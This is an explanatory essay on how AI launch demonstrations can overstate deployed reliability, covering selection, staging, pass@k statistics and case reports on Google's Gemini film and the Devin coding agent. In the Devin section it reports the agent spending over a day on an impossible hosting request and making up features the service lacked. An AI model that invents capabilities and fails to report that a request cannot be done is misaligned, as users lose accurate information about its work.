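# AI launch demonstrations and the reliability of the systems people get

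## What a launch demonstration leaves out

Companies that build artificial intelligence usually introduce a new system to the public with a launch demonstration, which can be a video, a live event or a published result, such as a score on a well-known test. Customers, investors and journalists form a view of the system from the demonstration, often before any of them can try it. Some systems work as well as the demonstration suggested, but others do worse or need more help from people than a viewer would have guessed.

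A launch demonstration can mislead people without anyone lying, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has built a booking agent, an AI model that books trips in several steps using tools such as a web browser. In the company's launch film, a woman asks for a train to Lyon on Friday evening, a hotel near the station for under 120 euros and a train home on Sunday. The agent searches, fills in the forms and pays, and she has her tickets in ninety seconds. In the first week after the agent goes on sale, 1,000 customers each ask it for one trip. It makes the right booking without help for 720 of them. Another 130 get the right booking only because the customer corrects a wrong date or an employee completes a payment that the agent could not. The remaining 150 get the wrong trip or none.

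An intervention is any moment when a person corrects the system, takes over from it or finishes its work. The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts, for a stated task and definition of success. The denominator of a success or failure rate is the total number of attempts, uses or miles it covers.

The company can choose what counts as a success and which requests to include in the total. It could truthfully report a success rate of 72% if success means a correct booking with no intervention, or 85% if assisted bookings count too. If 100 of the failed requests broke down before the payment page and the company excludes them as "incomplete sessions", the total falls from 1,000 to 900 and the 72% becomes 80%. All three figures describe the same agent in the same week, while the film shows one success and omits the number of attempts.

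Customers need to know the agent's deployed reliability, meaning how consistently the released system does the job for ordinary users under ordinary conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable item does what is required of it, without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. The film doesn't establish the requirement, the period or the conditions. To do so, someone would have to define a correct booking, watch the agent for much longer than ninety seconds, and describe the requests and websites it will encounter.

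### Six sources of the gap

Six things can separate the filmed booking from the customers' week. Several may be present at once, and a viewer usually cannot tell which.

A launch demonstration can leave out failed attempts. The company may have filmed the same request twelve times and published the take that worked. Researchers call this best-of-n when they apply it to a model's outputs.

A demonstration may also use an easy task or a prepared setting. Booking a trip to Lyon for one traveller on a quiet Friday is simpler than booking one for a family of five with a dog and an expired railcard, and the developer can also pick a booking site that the agent has handled hundreds of times. The practice is much older than AI agents. Lunenfeld (1998), who spent years working trade shows for the computer graphics industry, recalled never feeling so in control of a digital system as in "demo-mode",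 running through a set series of routines.

A demonstration may also be edited and sped up, so that ninety seconds on screen may represent eleven minutes of work with two wrong turns cut out. Presenters have an innocent reason for some of this, because live technology breaks. O'Reilly's *Driving Technical Change*, a book of advice for people who want colleagues to adopt new tools, warns that anyone who gives enough live demonstrations will eventually fail in front of an audience. It suggests keeping finished code in reserve, or a screen recording of the whole process working. Such a recording is a sensible precaution, but it becomes misleading when the audience takes it for a live run.

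The fourth source is unseen human help. When the agent stalled at the payment page, an employee in the next room may have typed in the card details. For robots and vehicles, this help is often teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine remotely. A company may reasonably keep helpers on after the launch, but the price and speed of the service then depend on them. Viewers who do not know about the helpers credit the machine with their work.

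Fifth, the version in the film may differ from the version on sale. The company may have filmed its largest model inside an elaborate scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries), then sold a smaller model with fewer retries because the filmed setup costs too much to run for everyone. But a version released months after the film may well be better than the one in it.

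The last source is a loose definition of success. The film ends on a confirmation page, and if the company counts every confirmation page as a success, it will count a hotel booking as successful even when the room is booked for the wrong weekend.

Most of what a launch demonstration leaves out results from selection or staging. Selection means showing only some of the attempts, tasks or model versions the developer tried. Staging means arranging what the audience sees, by editing, scripting, a prepared setting or unseen human help. Neither implies bad faith. A loose definition of success is a separate problem, and perhaps the hardest to notice, because a developer could publish every attempt, unedited, and still report a success rate that includes results no customer would consider successful.

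### What a demonstration does show

A demonstration can establish that something is possible at least once. If the agent in the film really made the booking, then software of this kind can make such a booking, which is worth knowing, especially when people had doubted it.

A demonstration can show that a system is able to do a task at least once, even if the company chose the one success from fifty attempts. Hidden human help undermines that evidence. If an employee typed in the card details, for example, the film doesn't show that the agent can make a payment. Viewers who only want to know whether a task is possible should therefore worry about hidden help first, while those thinking of buying the system should worry about both hidden help and selection.

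Developers have good reasons to demonstrate their systems as well as describe them. In a chapter of *TECH* (2023), edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, the sociologist Claude Rosental reports on a 2020 technology conference in Jerusalem with more than 23,000 registered participants, 470 of them venture capitalists. One session was titled "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow". Entrepreneurs used demonstrations at the conference to find investors, partners and clients. Investors used them to decide where to put their money, and journalists got pictures and a story.

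Rosental describes one performance from that session. The founder of a young company presented a radar, built into a Wi-Fi box, that detects when an elderly person falls at home. A visibly young actor played a man of 80. He walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell, while screens showed the radar following him, an alert reaching his son's phone and a call to an ambulance. The demonstration took three minutes and nine seconds. Rosental notes that the scenario was simple and included few of the product's features, and finds both typical of the industry, where presenters copy the style of Apple's Steve Jobs.

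The audience in Jerusalem saw one fall and one alert. A family thinking of buying the radar would want to know how many falls it misses and how often it calls an ambulance for somebody who has dropped into a chair. A three-minute scene written around a fall cannot show how often false alarms happen, because counting them takes weeks of uneventful evenings.

Audiences tend to treat a vivid event as proof of more than it shows, and presenters sometimes encourage them. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, describe a British example from 1984. The public was uneasy about trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, so the Central Electricity Generating Board had a diesel train run head-on into one of its fuel containers at a hundred miles per hour, in front of television cameras. Afterwards the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced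 by anything. The crash was real, and it was good evidence about that container in that collision, but it could not test the other kinds of accident that also mattered to whether the containers were safe in general.

### Concept films, prototypes and products on sale

How much a viewer can infer depends on the kind of presentation. A concept film shows something the developer would like to build. Actors and animators can make all of it without a working system, so the film is evidence only of what the developer intends and has no success rate.

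A prototype does work, at least partly and when its makers operate it. The fall detector was a prototype, as its founder said on stage. It makes sense to ask how many attempts a prototype's makers needed and who was helping, but outsiders can seldom check the answer. Some working demonstrations are never meant to become products. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe designing one for SunSoft, a software company, to show off a technology called NEO. The demonstration ran on NEO itself, but they call it primarily a marketing tool, not a product.

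Once a product is on sale, outsiders can try it on tasks the developer did not choose and measure how reliable it is in use. Many AI launches fall somewhere between demonstration and general sale. A developer may show a prototype, open it to a few invited users months later, and eventually sell a changed version to the public. Before calling any difference between the demonstration and the product a broken promise, one has to establish which stage the demonstration belonged to and whether the developer made that clear.

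### Possible once and dependable

A demonstration can show that an AI agent is able to do a task without showing how often it succeeds. *ResearchGym* (2026) set an agent real AI research tasks, each with an existing method to beat, and measured its success in three ways over the same 15 full runs. About 85% of the agent's individual actions ran without an error. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the existing method on the main sub-task in one run out of 15, or 6.7%. A film of that one run would have been genuine, but it would have left out the other 14. The figures date from February 2026 and newer models may well do better, but the gap between 85% and 6.7% comes from what was counted, and anyone reporting on a better model would still have to choose what to count.

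Even an honest success rate leaves something out, because it is an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that capability and reliability are separate properties, and they borrow four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For the booking agent these would be as follows:

- Consistency: the same request has the same outcome on Monday and on Tuesday.
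- Robustness: the agent copes when a website times out, or when a customer writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability: when the agent reports that it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.
- Safety: when it fails, it leaves an unpaid basket behind and not two sets of non-refundable tickets.

One measure of consistency can distinguish between systems with the same average success rate. To compute it, researchers run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two booking agents each have a success rate of 72%. The first always handles the same 72% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest, perhaps because those all involve more than one country. Its consistency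 is 1. The second has a 72% chance of success on any request, so its consistency is (0.44)², or about 0.19. Customers can learn which requests the first agent gets wrong, but they have to check every booking the second one makes.

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that a system succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k for the probability that it succeeds in all k. A launch film is evidence about pass@k, but a customer who uses the system to make bookings every week depends on something closer to pass^k.

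How reliable a system has to be depends on its use. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish tools that assist a person, who reviews the output, from tools that act unattended. An assistive tool can make more mistakes and still be acceptable. For unattended work with high stakes, they think an agent would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the unpredictability of its remaining errors stopped mattering. They present this as a judgement and say they may be wrong about how fast agents will reach that level.

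*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with teams that run AI agents, finds that reliability is still the main obstacle. The teams work around this by restricting what the agent may do. In one case, an agent writes bug reports for engineers to review and cannot change the live system. Other agents serve only their company's own employees, who can catch mistakes quickly. A dependable product may therefore do much less than the system in the launch demonstration and still be useful.

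### Kinds of evidence

Formal testing does not always supply the information that a demonstration film leaves out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, concludes that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Each kind of evidence suits a different question. Case reports can establish what happened at one launch, but they are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because a launch that goes wrong attracts more reporters than one that goes as planned.

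| Kind of evidence | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How much can one infer about a success rate from one success, or from the best of many attempts? |
| Case reports | What did a developer show at a particular launch, and what did viewers not see? |
| Launch scores | How much of a headline score comes from repeated attempts or a special set-up? |
| Controlled tests of agents and robots | How often does a system succeed when the testers count every attempt? |
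| Records and surveys of systems in use | How well does a system work for ordinary users, and how often do people intervene? |
| Safety tests | Does a safeguard that worked in a demonstration also work over many attempts, including hostile ones? |
| Legal rulings | When does a demonstration mislead buyers or investors in the eyes of the law? |

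## What one success, or the best of many, can prove

A film of an AI agent making one correct booking could show an agent that nearly always books correctly or one that rarely does. How much the film should change a viewer's opinion of the agent depends on how many attempts the company made to get it. The same reasoning applies to robots and test scores.

### The best of many attempts

Let p be the agent's success rate on the filmed request. Suppose for now that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

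1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the company films 20 attempts by an agent that gets the booking right only 20% of the time, it has a 98.8% chance of at least one good take, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. With an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of a good take is still 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts, which would be tedious with a robot but is easy with software.

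A film of one success hardly distinguishes a good agent from a bad one if the company chose it from 20 attempts. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 20%. If the company makes a single attempt and publishes the result whatever it is, the better agent is 4.5 times as likely to produce a success. If the company makes 20 attempts and publishes one that succeeded, either agent will almost always succeed at least once, and the ratio falls to 1.01.

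### How far a clip should move a viewer

Bayes' theorem can quantify how much the film should change a viewer's estimate of the agent's success rate, p. Suppose the viewer starts with no idea how good the agent is and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this uniform prior, the expected success rate is 0.50. After seeing the film, the viewer multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability that an agent with that success rate would have produced such a film, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

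If the company made only one attempt, that probability is p. Weight shifts toward high success rates, and the expected rate becomes the integral of p² divided by the integral of p, which is (1/3) ÷ (1/2), or about 0.67. In general, after n successes in n trials, the expected rate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this rule to ask how far engineers should trust a software development method that has worked every time so far.

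If the company made 20 attempts and showed a successful one, the viewer has learned only that at least one of the 20 succeeded. For a system with success rate p, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is close to 1 for any p above 20%, so multiplying by it barely changes the weights on those rates. If all success rates had equal weight beforehand, the expected rate after at least one success in n attempts is (n + 3)/(2(n + 2)), which is about 0.52 when n is 20 and falls towards 0.50 as n grows.

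| What the viewer knows | Expected success rate | Chance that the rate is below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 20% |
| The only attempt succeeded | 0.67 | 4% |
| At least one of 20 attempts succeeded | 0.52 | 16% |

Viewers seldom know how many attempts a company made. Suppose this viewer thinks one attempt and 20 attempts are equally likely, and assumes the company would have released nothing if every attempt had failed. The film is then evidence of many attempts, because 20 attempts are more likely than one to produce a success. The probability that the company made 20 attempts rises from 50% to 66%, and the expected success rate is 0.57.

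All of these numbers depend on the uniform prior, and other priors are possible. Someone who gave even odds that no software could make such a booking, and otherwise had no idea of the rate, would start with an expected rate of 0.25. A genuine success shows that the task is possible, however many takes it needed, and raises that person's expected rate to 0.52. A selected clip can therefore greatly change the estimate of someone who doubted that the task was possible, while barely changing the estimate of someone who already believed it was.

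### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the same as the best-of-n formula. Pass^k (success in all k attempts) is pᵏ. If p = 0.7, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and pass^3 is 0.7³, or about 34%. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) attributes the same two figures to empirical testing, but they are better read as an illustration than as a measurement, because anyone can get them from the formulas by assuming a 70% success rate on every task.

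Pass@k describes what the user gets if a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can automatically recognise a good output. The user can then let the system try k times and keep what passes, though this takes extra attempts. Without such a check, as with a non-refundable hotel booking, pass@k can overstate how reliable the system is.

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers run the task n times, count c successes and estimate both figures from those. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The standard estimates are:

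- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The estimates of pass@k and pass^k both come from looking at every possible group of k runs among the n runs recorded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the runs. One of those groups contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 35/120, or 29%.

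The simpler method of substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the formulas gives answers that are wrong on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimate above, found that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that it overestimates pass^k, because raising the observed rate to a high power magnifies the error from lucky samples more than the error from unlucky ones.

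The standard estimates are right on average, but for a single task they can be wildly noisy. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and a tester runs the task 10 times:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Standard estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
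| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who sees 8 successes, the most likely result, reports 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure. With 9 successes the estimate would be 20%, and with 10 it would be 100%. Over many repetitions, the standard estimates average the correct 17%, while the shortcut averages 29%.

Testers differ in which estimate they use. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on business tasks with 20 attempts per task, reports the shortcut despite its bias. The standard estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so on hard tasks a weak model and a hopeless one can both score zero. Averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise in either estimate. For pass@k on a set of 974 programming problems, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) puts the worst-case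 margin of error at between 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points, and recommends that the number of runs per problem be at least two to four times k. A pass^8 figure based on ten runs of one showcase task has no averaging across tasks to reduce its noise.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The 97% and 34% in the earlier example hold only if the agent has the same 70% chance on every task, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks in a test and succeeds a quarter of the time on the other 40%. Its average is still 70%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. But pass@3 falls to 83%, because the agent often fails a hard task three times in a row, and pass^3 rises to 61%, because it never fails the easy ones. The difference in pass^k is larger at k = 10. An agent with a uniform 70% chance would complete all ten runs on fewer than 3% of tasks, while this agent would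 do so on 60%.

An average success rate isn't enough to work out pass^k, so testers have to compute it for each task and then average the results. Published figures can show how much the tasks vary in difficulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for one agent. If every task had been equally hard for it, a pass^10 of 36% would imply a success rate of about 90% per attempt, and ten attempts would have solved practically every task instead of 78%. The agent must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

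Unequal difficulty also limits what testers gain by repeating the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts, one from luck within each task and one from the choice of tasks. If M tasks each have N runs, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(N × M)

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to chance in a single run. More runs per task shrink only the term containing q. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Similarly, a demonstration that repeats three favourite tasks a hundred times gives a precise success rate for those tasks but little evidence about a customer's tasks.

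### Many steps in a row

A short film of a few flawless steps is weak evidence that an agent can complete a long task such as a booking, because small error rates accumulate. If a task has N steps, the agent gets each right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pᴺ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 69-step task just under half the time. To complete 50 steps nine times out of ten, it needs to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

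This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it still errs on 1% of steps but fixes half of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%, the same as if it made half as many errors and fixed none. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the chance is 95%.

The evidence on whether agents recover from mistakes is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often did not get back on track after making one. The calculation can then be too optimistic, because one mistake makes the next more likely. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found improvement when it compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with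 failed runs by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat the action that had failed, and the newer one was markedly better at adapting to a mistake.

The same METR work measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a human needs for the task. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that success might fall with task length because an agent has a constant risk of failing per minute of human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A strictly constant risk would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% one. Ord presented the idea as suggestive, and in early 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

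Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind can't support that conclusion, again because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and half have one of ten hours, success falls steeply with length at first and then slowly, as if the risk were declining, though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining risk. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the risk rises during a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. The simple formula is therefore only a baseline for extrapolating from a short demonstration to a long job, and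 the long job still needs to be tested directly.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company publishes all 20 of its attempts instead of just a film, and every attempt succeeded. The observed success rate is 100%, but an imperfect agent can easily have a run like that. A lower limit for the true success rate is the value of p at which 20 straight successes would happen only 5% of the time. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives 86%, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 86%. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows 2.5% at each end, runs from 83% to 100%.

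The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the limit f satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 trials the rule gives 15%, slightly more than the exact 14%, and the approximation improves as n grows.

| Success rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
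|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The bottom two rows show the range of reliability that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan thought an agent would need for unattended, high-stakes work. Any failure increases the number of trials needed. Showing 99% reliability with one failure takes about 470 trials.

For success rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%, an approximate 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. The booking agent that handled 720 of 1,000 requests correctly has a success rate of 72%, give or take 3 percentage points. If the company had counted only 20 requests and found 14 successes, it could have reported 70%, give or take 20 percentage points.

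None of these limits holds if the company chooses which trials to count after seeing the results. An agent with a 90% success rate completes a batch of 20 trials without failure 12% of the time. If the company runs ten batches and publishes the best, there is a 73% chance that the published batch will be perfect, and a reader who applied the rule of three to it would be falsely reassured. The same selection can happen when a developer tests several model versions and reports only the best result.

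### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini considered the best possible test result, no failures. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and a program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 faultless hours, the program has an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to see a billion faultless hours before the program had an even chance of completing another billion.

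Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In another of their examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. For the test to support the million-hour figure, they essentially have to believe it before the test begins.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take. For a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. By their calculation, testing to the same requirement takes only 16 days if the system receives a new input once a month in real use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Some software agents are closer to this case than aircraft are, because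 a developer can run thousands of copies at once on a simulated website. But someone has to decide whether each result is correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. The simulated website also has to fail in the ways that real ones do.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate for US human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reported crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the fleet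 could show that its crash rate is no worse by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take a month.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected to the assumption of 100 cars. If 100,000 vehicles each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. The arithmetic is right, and a larger fleet does help. But a fleet that large probably consists of cars the public already uses, so the evidence would come after the decision to release them. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before that decision.

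Testing is still worthwhile. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing while accepting that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. For most AI products the target is far lower than one failure in a billion hours, so a few hundred or a few thousand honest trials would resolve much of the uncertainty about their reliability.

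### When the assumptions fail

Nearly all of this arithmetic assumes independent attempts. Runs that a tester starts together often share a server, a version of a website or a nearly fixed way of generating text, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs, 20 runs measure a success rate about as precisely as four independent ones. Testers can also overstate the number of independent attempts by counting the wrong thing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating the test cases for one piece of code as separate attempts at writing it. In use, a shared cause can suddenly produce many failures, as when an airline redesigns its payment page and every customer's booking fails that afternoon.

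The calculations also assume that customers bring the same mix of tasks as the testers did. The agent that always succeeds on easy tasks and succeeds a quarter of the time on hard ones scores 70% on a test where 60% of the tasks are easy. If only 30% of customers' requests are easy, the same agent succeeds 47.5% of the time. More runs of the original test would not have revealed this drop. Small changes in the surroundings can matter too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that purely cosmetic changes to the computer desktop made one leading model less consistent.

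Finally, the system has to stay the same. Companies update models, prompts and tools after launch, usually to improve them, and trials of the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They saw no way to be confident that a repaired program was even as reliable as before, except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

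## Case reports: launches of assistants and software agents

Companies seldom publish how many attempts a demonstration took or how much people helped the system, but reporters, outside engineers and sometimes the companies themselves have revealed some of these details for a few launches. The four cases below, from 2023 to 2026, cover a general AI model, a coding agent, a phone assistant and a scientific discovery.

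### Google's Gemini film

On 6 December 2023, Google released the film *Hands on with Gemini* to introduce Gemini, its new family of AI models. In the film, a person draws, handles objects and talks, while the AI appears to watch and answer aloud straight away. The person holds up a rubber duck and asks whether it will float. The AI seems unsure what the duck is made of until the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. The film had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

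Google stated in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, but did not mention there that Gemini had seen no video and heard no voice. Deseret News (2023) reported that when Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google about this, the company told her it had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The voice in the film was reading those prompts aloud. In the duck scene, Gemini received a photograph of the duck and then a typed message explaining that it squeaked when squeezed.

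Much of this was public on the day of the launch. Alongside the film, Google published *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post in which one of its creative directors set out many of the prompts. They show how much help the model had. Given only a photograph of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors when it was given photographs of all three hand shapes at once and a hint that they showed a game.

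The film also includes a game in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups and the player has to follow it as the cups move. Google's staff first typed in how the cups were numbered. They then gave Gemini two worked examples, each with photographs of a swap and a line of text recording where the ball now was. Gemini worked out the third swap correctly by itself. Chen added that it "won't always get this challenge right", and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

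In another scene, the person lays out a world map and asks for an idea for a game. Gemini seems to invent one on the spot. It gives a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and the person points to Australia. In the blog post, the person typed out the rules and gave examples of a wrong guess and a right one before Gemini produced its clue. The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game.

Google defended the video. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research, wrote that the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had only shortened them, according to Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's chatbot Bard, called the video "completely real" at a conference, according to Robison's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023).

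If the two executives were right, nobody made up the model's answers. But Google had changed the task. A system following live video has to detect the squeeze, the swap or the pointing finger among thousands of frames. Google's staff picked out these frames for Gemini and described some of the events in words. The film is therefore good evidence that Gemini could interpret a few well-chosen photographs with written hints, but no evidence that it could follow a live scene. The map game is also hard to reconcile with Vinyals's statement, unless Google also ran the shorter request and left it out of the blog post.

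It is less clear how many attempts Google made at each scene. The trade magazine Assembly reported that the researchers edited together successful responses, but the Google statement it quotes covers only the still frames and typed prompts. The remark about the cups means that Gemini sometimes failed at that trick, so Google probably left out some failed attempts.

Google introduced Gemini to the public with a film and a set of benchmark scores. The scores came from Gemini Ultra, which had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but Google did not plan to release Ultra until the following year. People who wanted to try Gemini that month could use it through Bard, which ran on a smaller, weaker version called Gemini Pro. Robison put Pro at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

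### Devin and the Upwork job

In March 2024 Cognition, a startup that had raised $21 million, introduced a coding agent called Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin has its own computer, with a web browser, a code editor and a command line, and users send it work through a chat program. One launch video appeared to show it completing a paid job from Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers.

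Along with the film, Cognition published Devin's score on SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs and feature requests in open-source projects. The company reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems, about three times as many as earlier systems, which means it failed at about six out of seven. The film would have given people a much higher opinion of Devin than the score would.

Carl Brown, a software engineer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the Upwork film with the customer's request and the software project it concerned. He accused Cognition of lying in a video that 80 Level, a game development site, reported on. The customer had asked for instructions for setting up an existing program on Amazon's cloud computers. The prompt that Devin received left this out, and Devin produced no such instructions.

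Brown also found that the customer's project did not contain the files in which Devin was shown fixing errors. He inferred that Devin had written those files itself and was fixing its own mistakes, which the video did not make clear. The project already included instructions for running the program, so the job may not have needed any new code.

Brown's main objection is that Devin did not deliver what the customer wanted. This objection would hold even if Devin had no unseen help and needed only one attempt. Devin did carry out a series of programming steps, and the film may show them faithfully, but a freelancer who delivered the same work would probably not have been paid. A viewer could discover this only by reading the original job posting.

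One job says little about how Devin would do on the next. Answer.AI, an AI research company, used it for a month on its own work, and Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, published the outcome of all 20 tasks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
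| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin successfully copied data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet in its first task, which took about an hour and only a few minutes of a person's time. It also built a tool to check the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn for a team member who sent every instruction from his phone. Its third success was researching how to write a chat bot. The sample code had errors, but the person who had asked for the research wanted only the general idea and was satisfied.

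One team member worked with Devin for several hours on a new feature, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. In a task that the team classed as inconclusive, someone asked Devin to run several applications in a way that the hosting service did not allow. Devin tried for more than a day and made up features that the service did not have. A competent engineer would have reported that the request was impossible.

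The team was most troubled that they could not predict which tasks would work. Tasks that looked similar to the early successes failed. In the table, Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, but this is only weak evidence of a pattern. If three successes fell at random among 20 tasks, all three would be among the other 11 about one time in seven. With so little evidence about which tasks would fail, a user would have to check everything Devin produced.

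Three successes in 20 is a success rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. Counting the inconclusive tasks as successes would double the rate to 30%. Answer.AI's work was not typical. Several of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that the company relies on and that Devin never used well, even with plenty of documentation. A company with more conventional software might have had more success. The team also seems to have judged the results informally, with each member deciding whether the outcome was useful.

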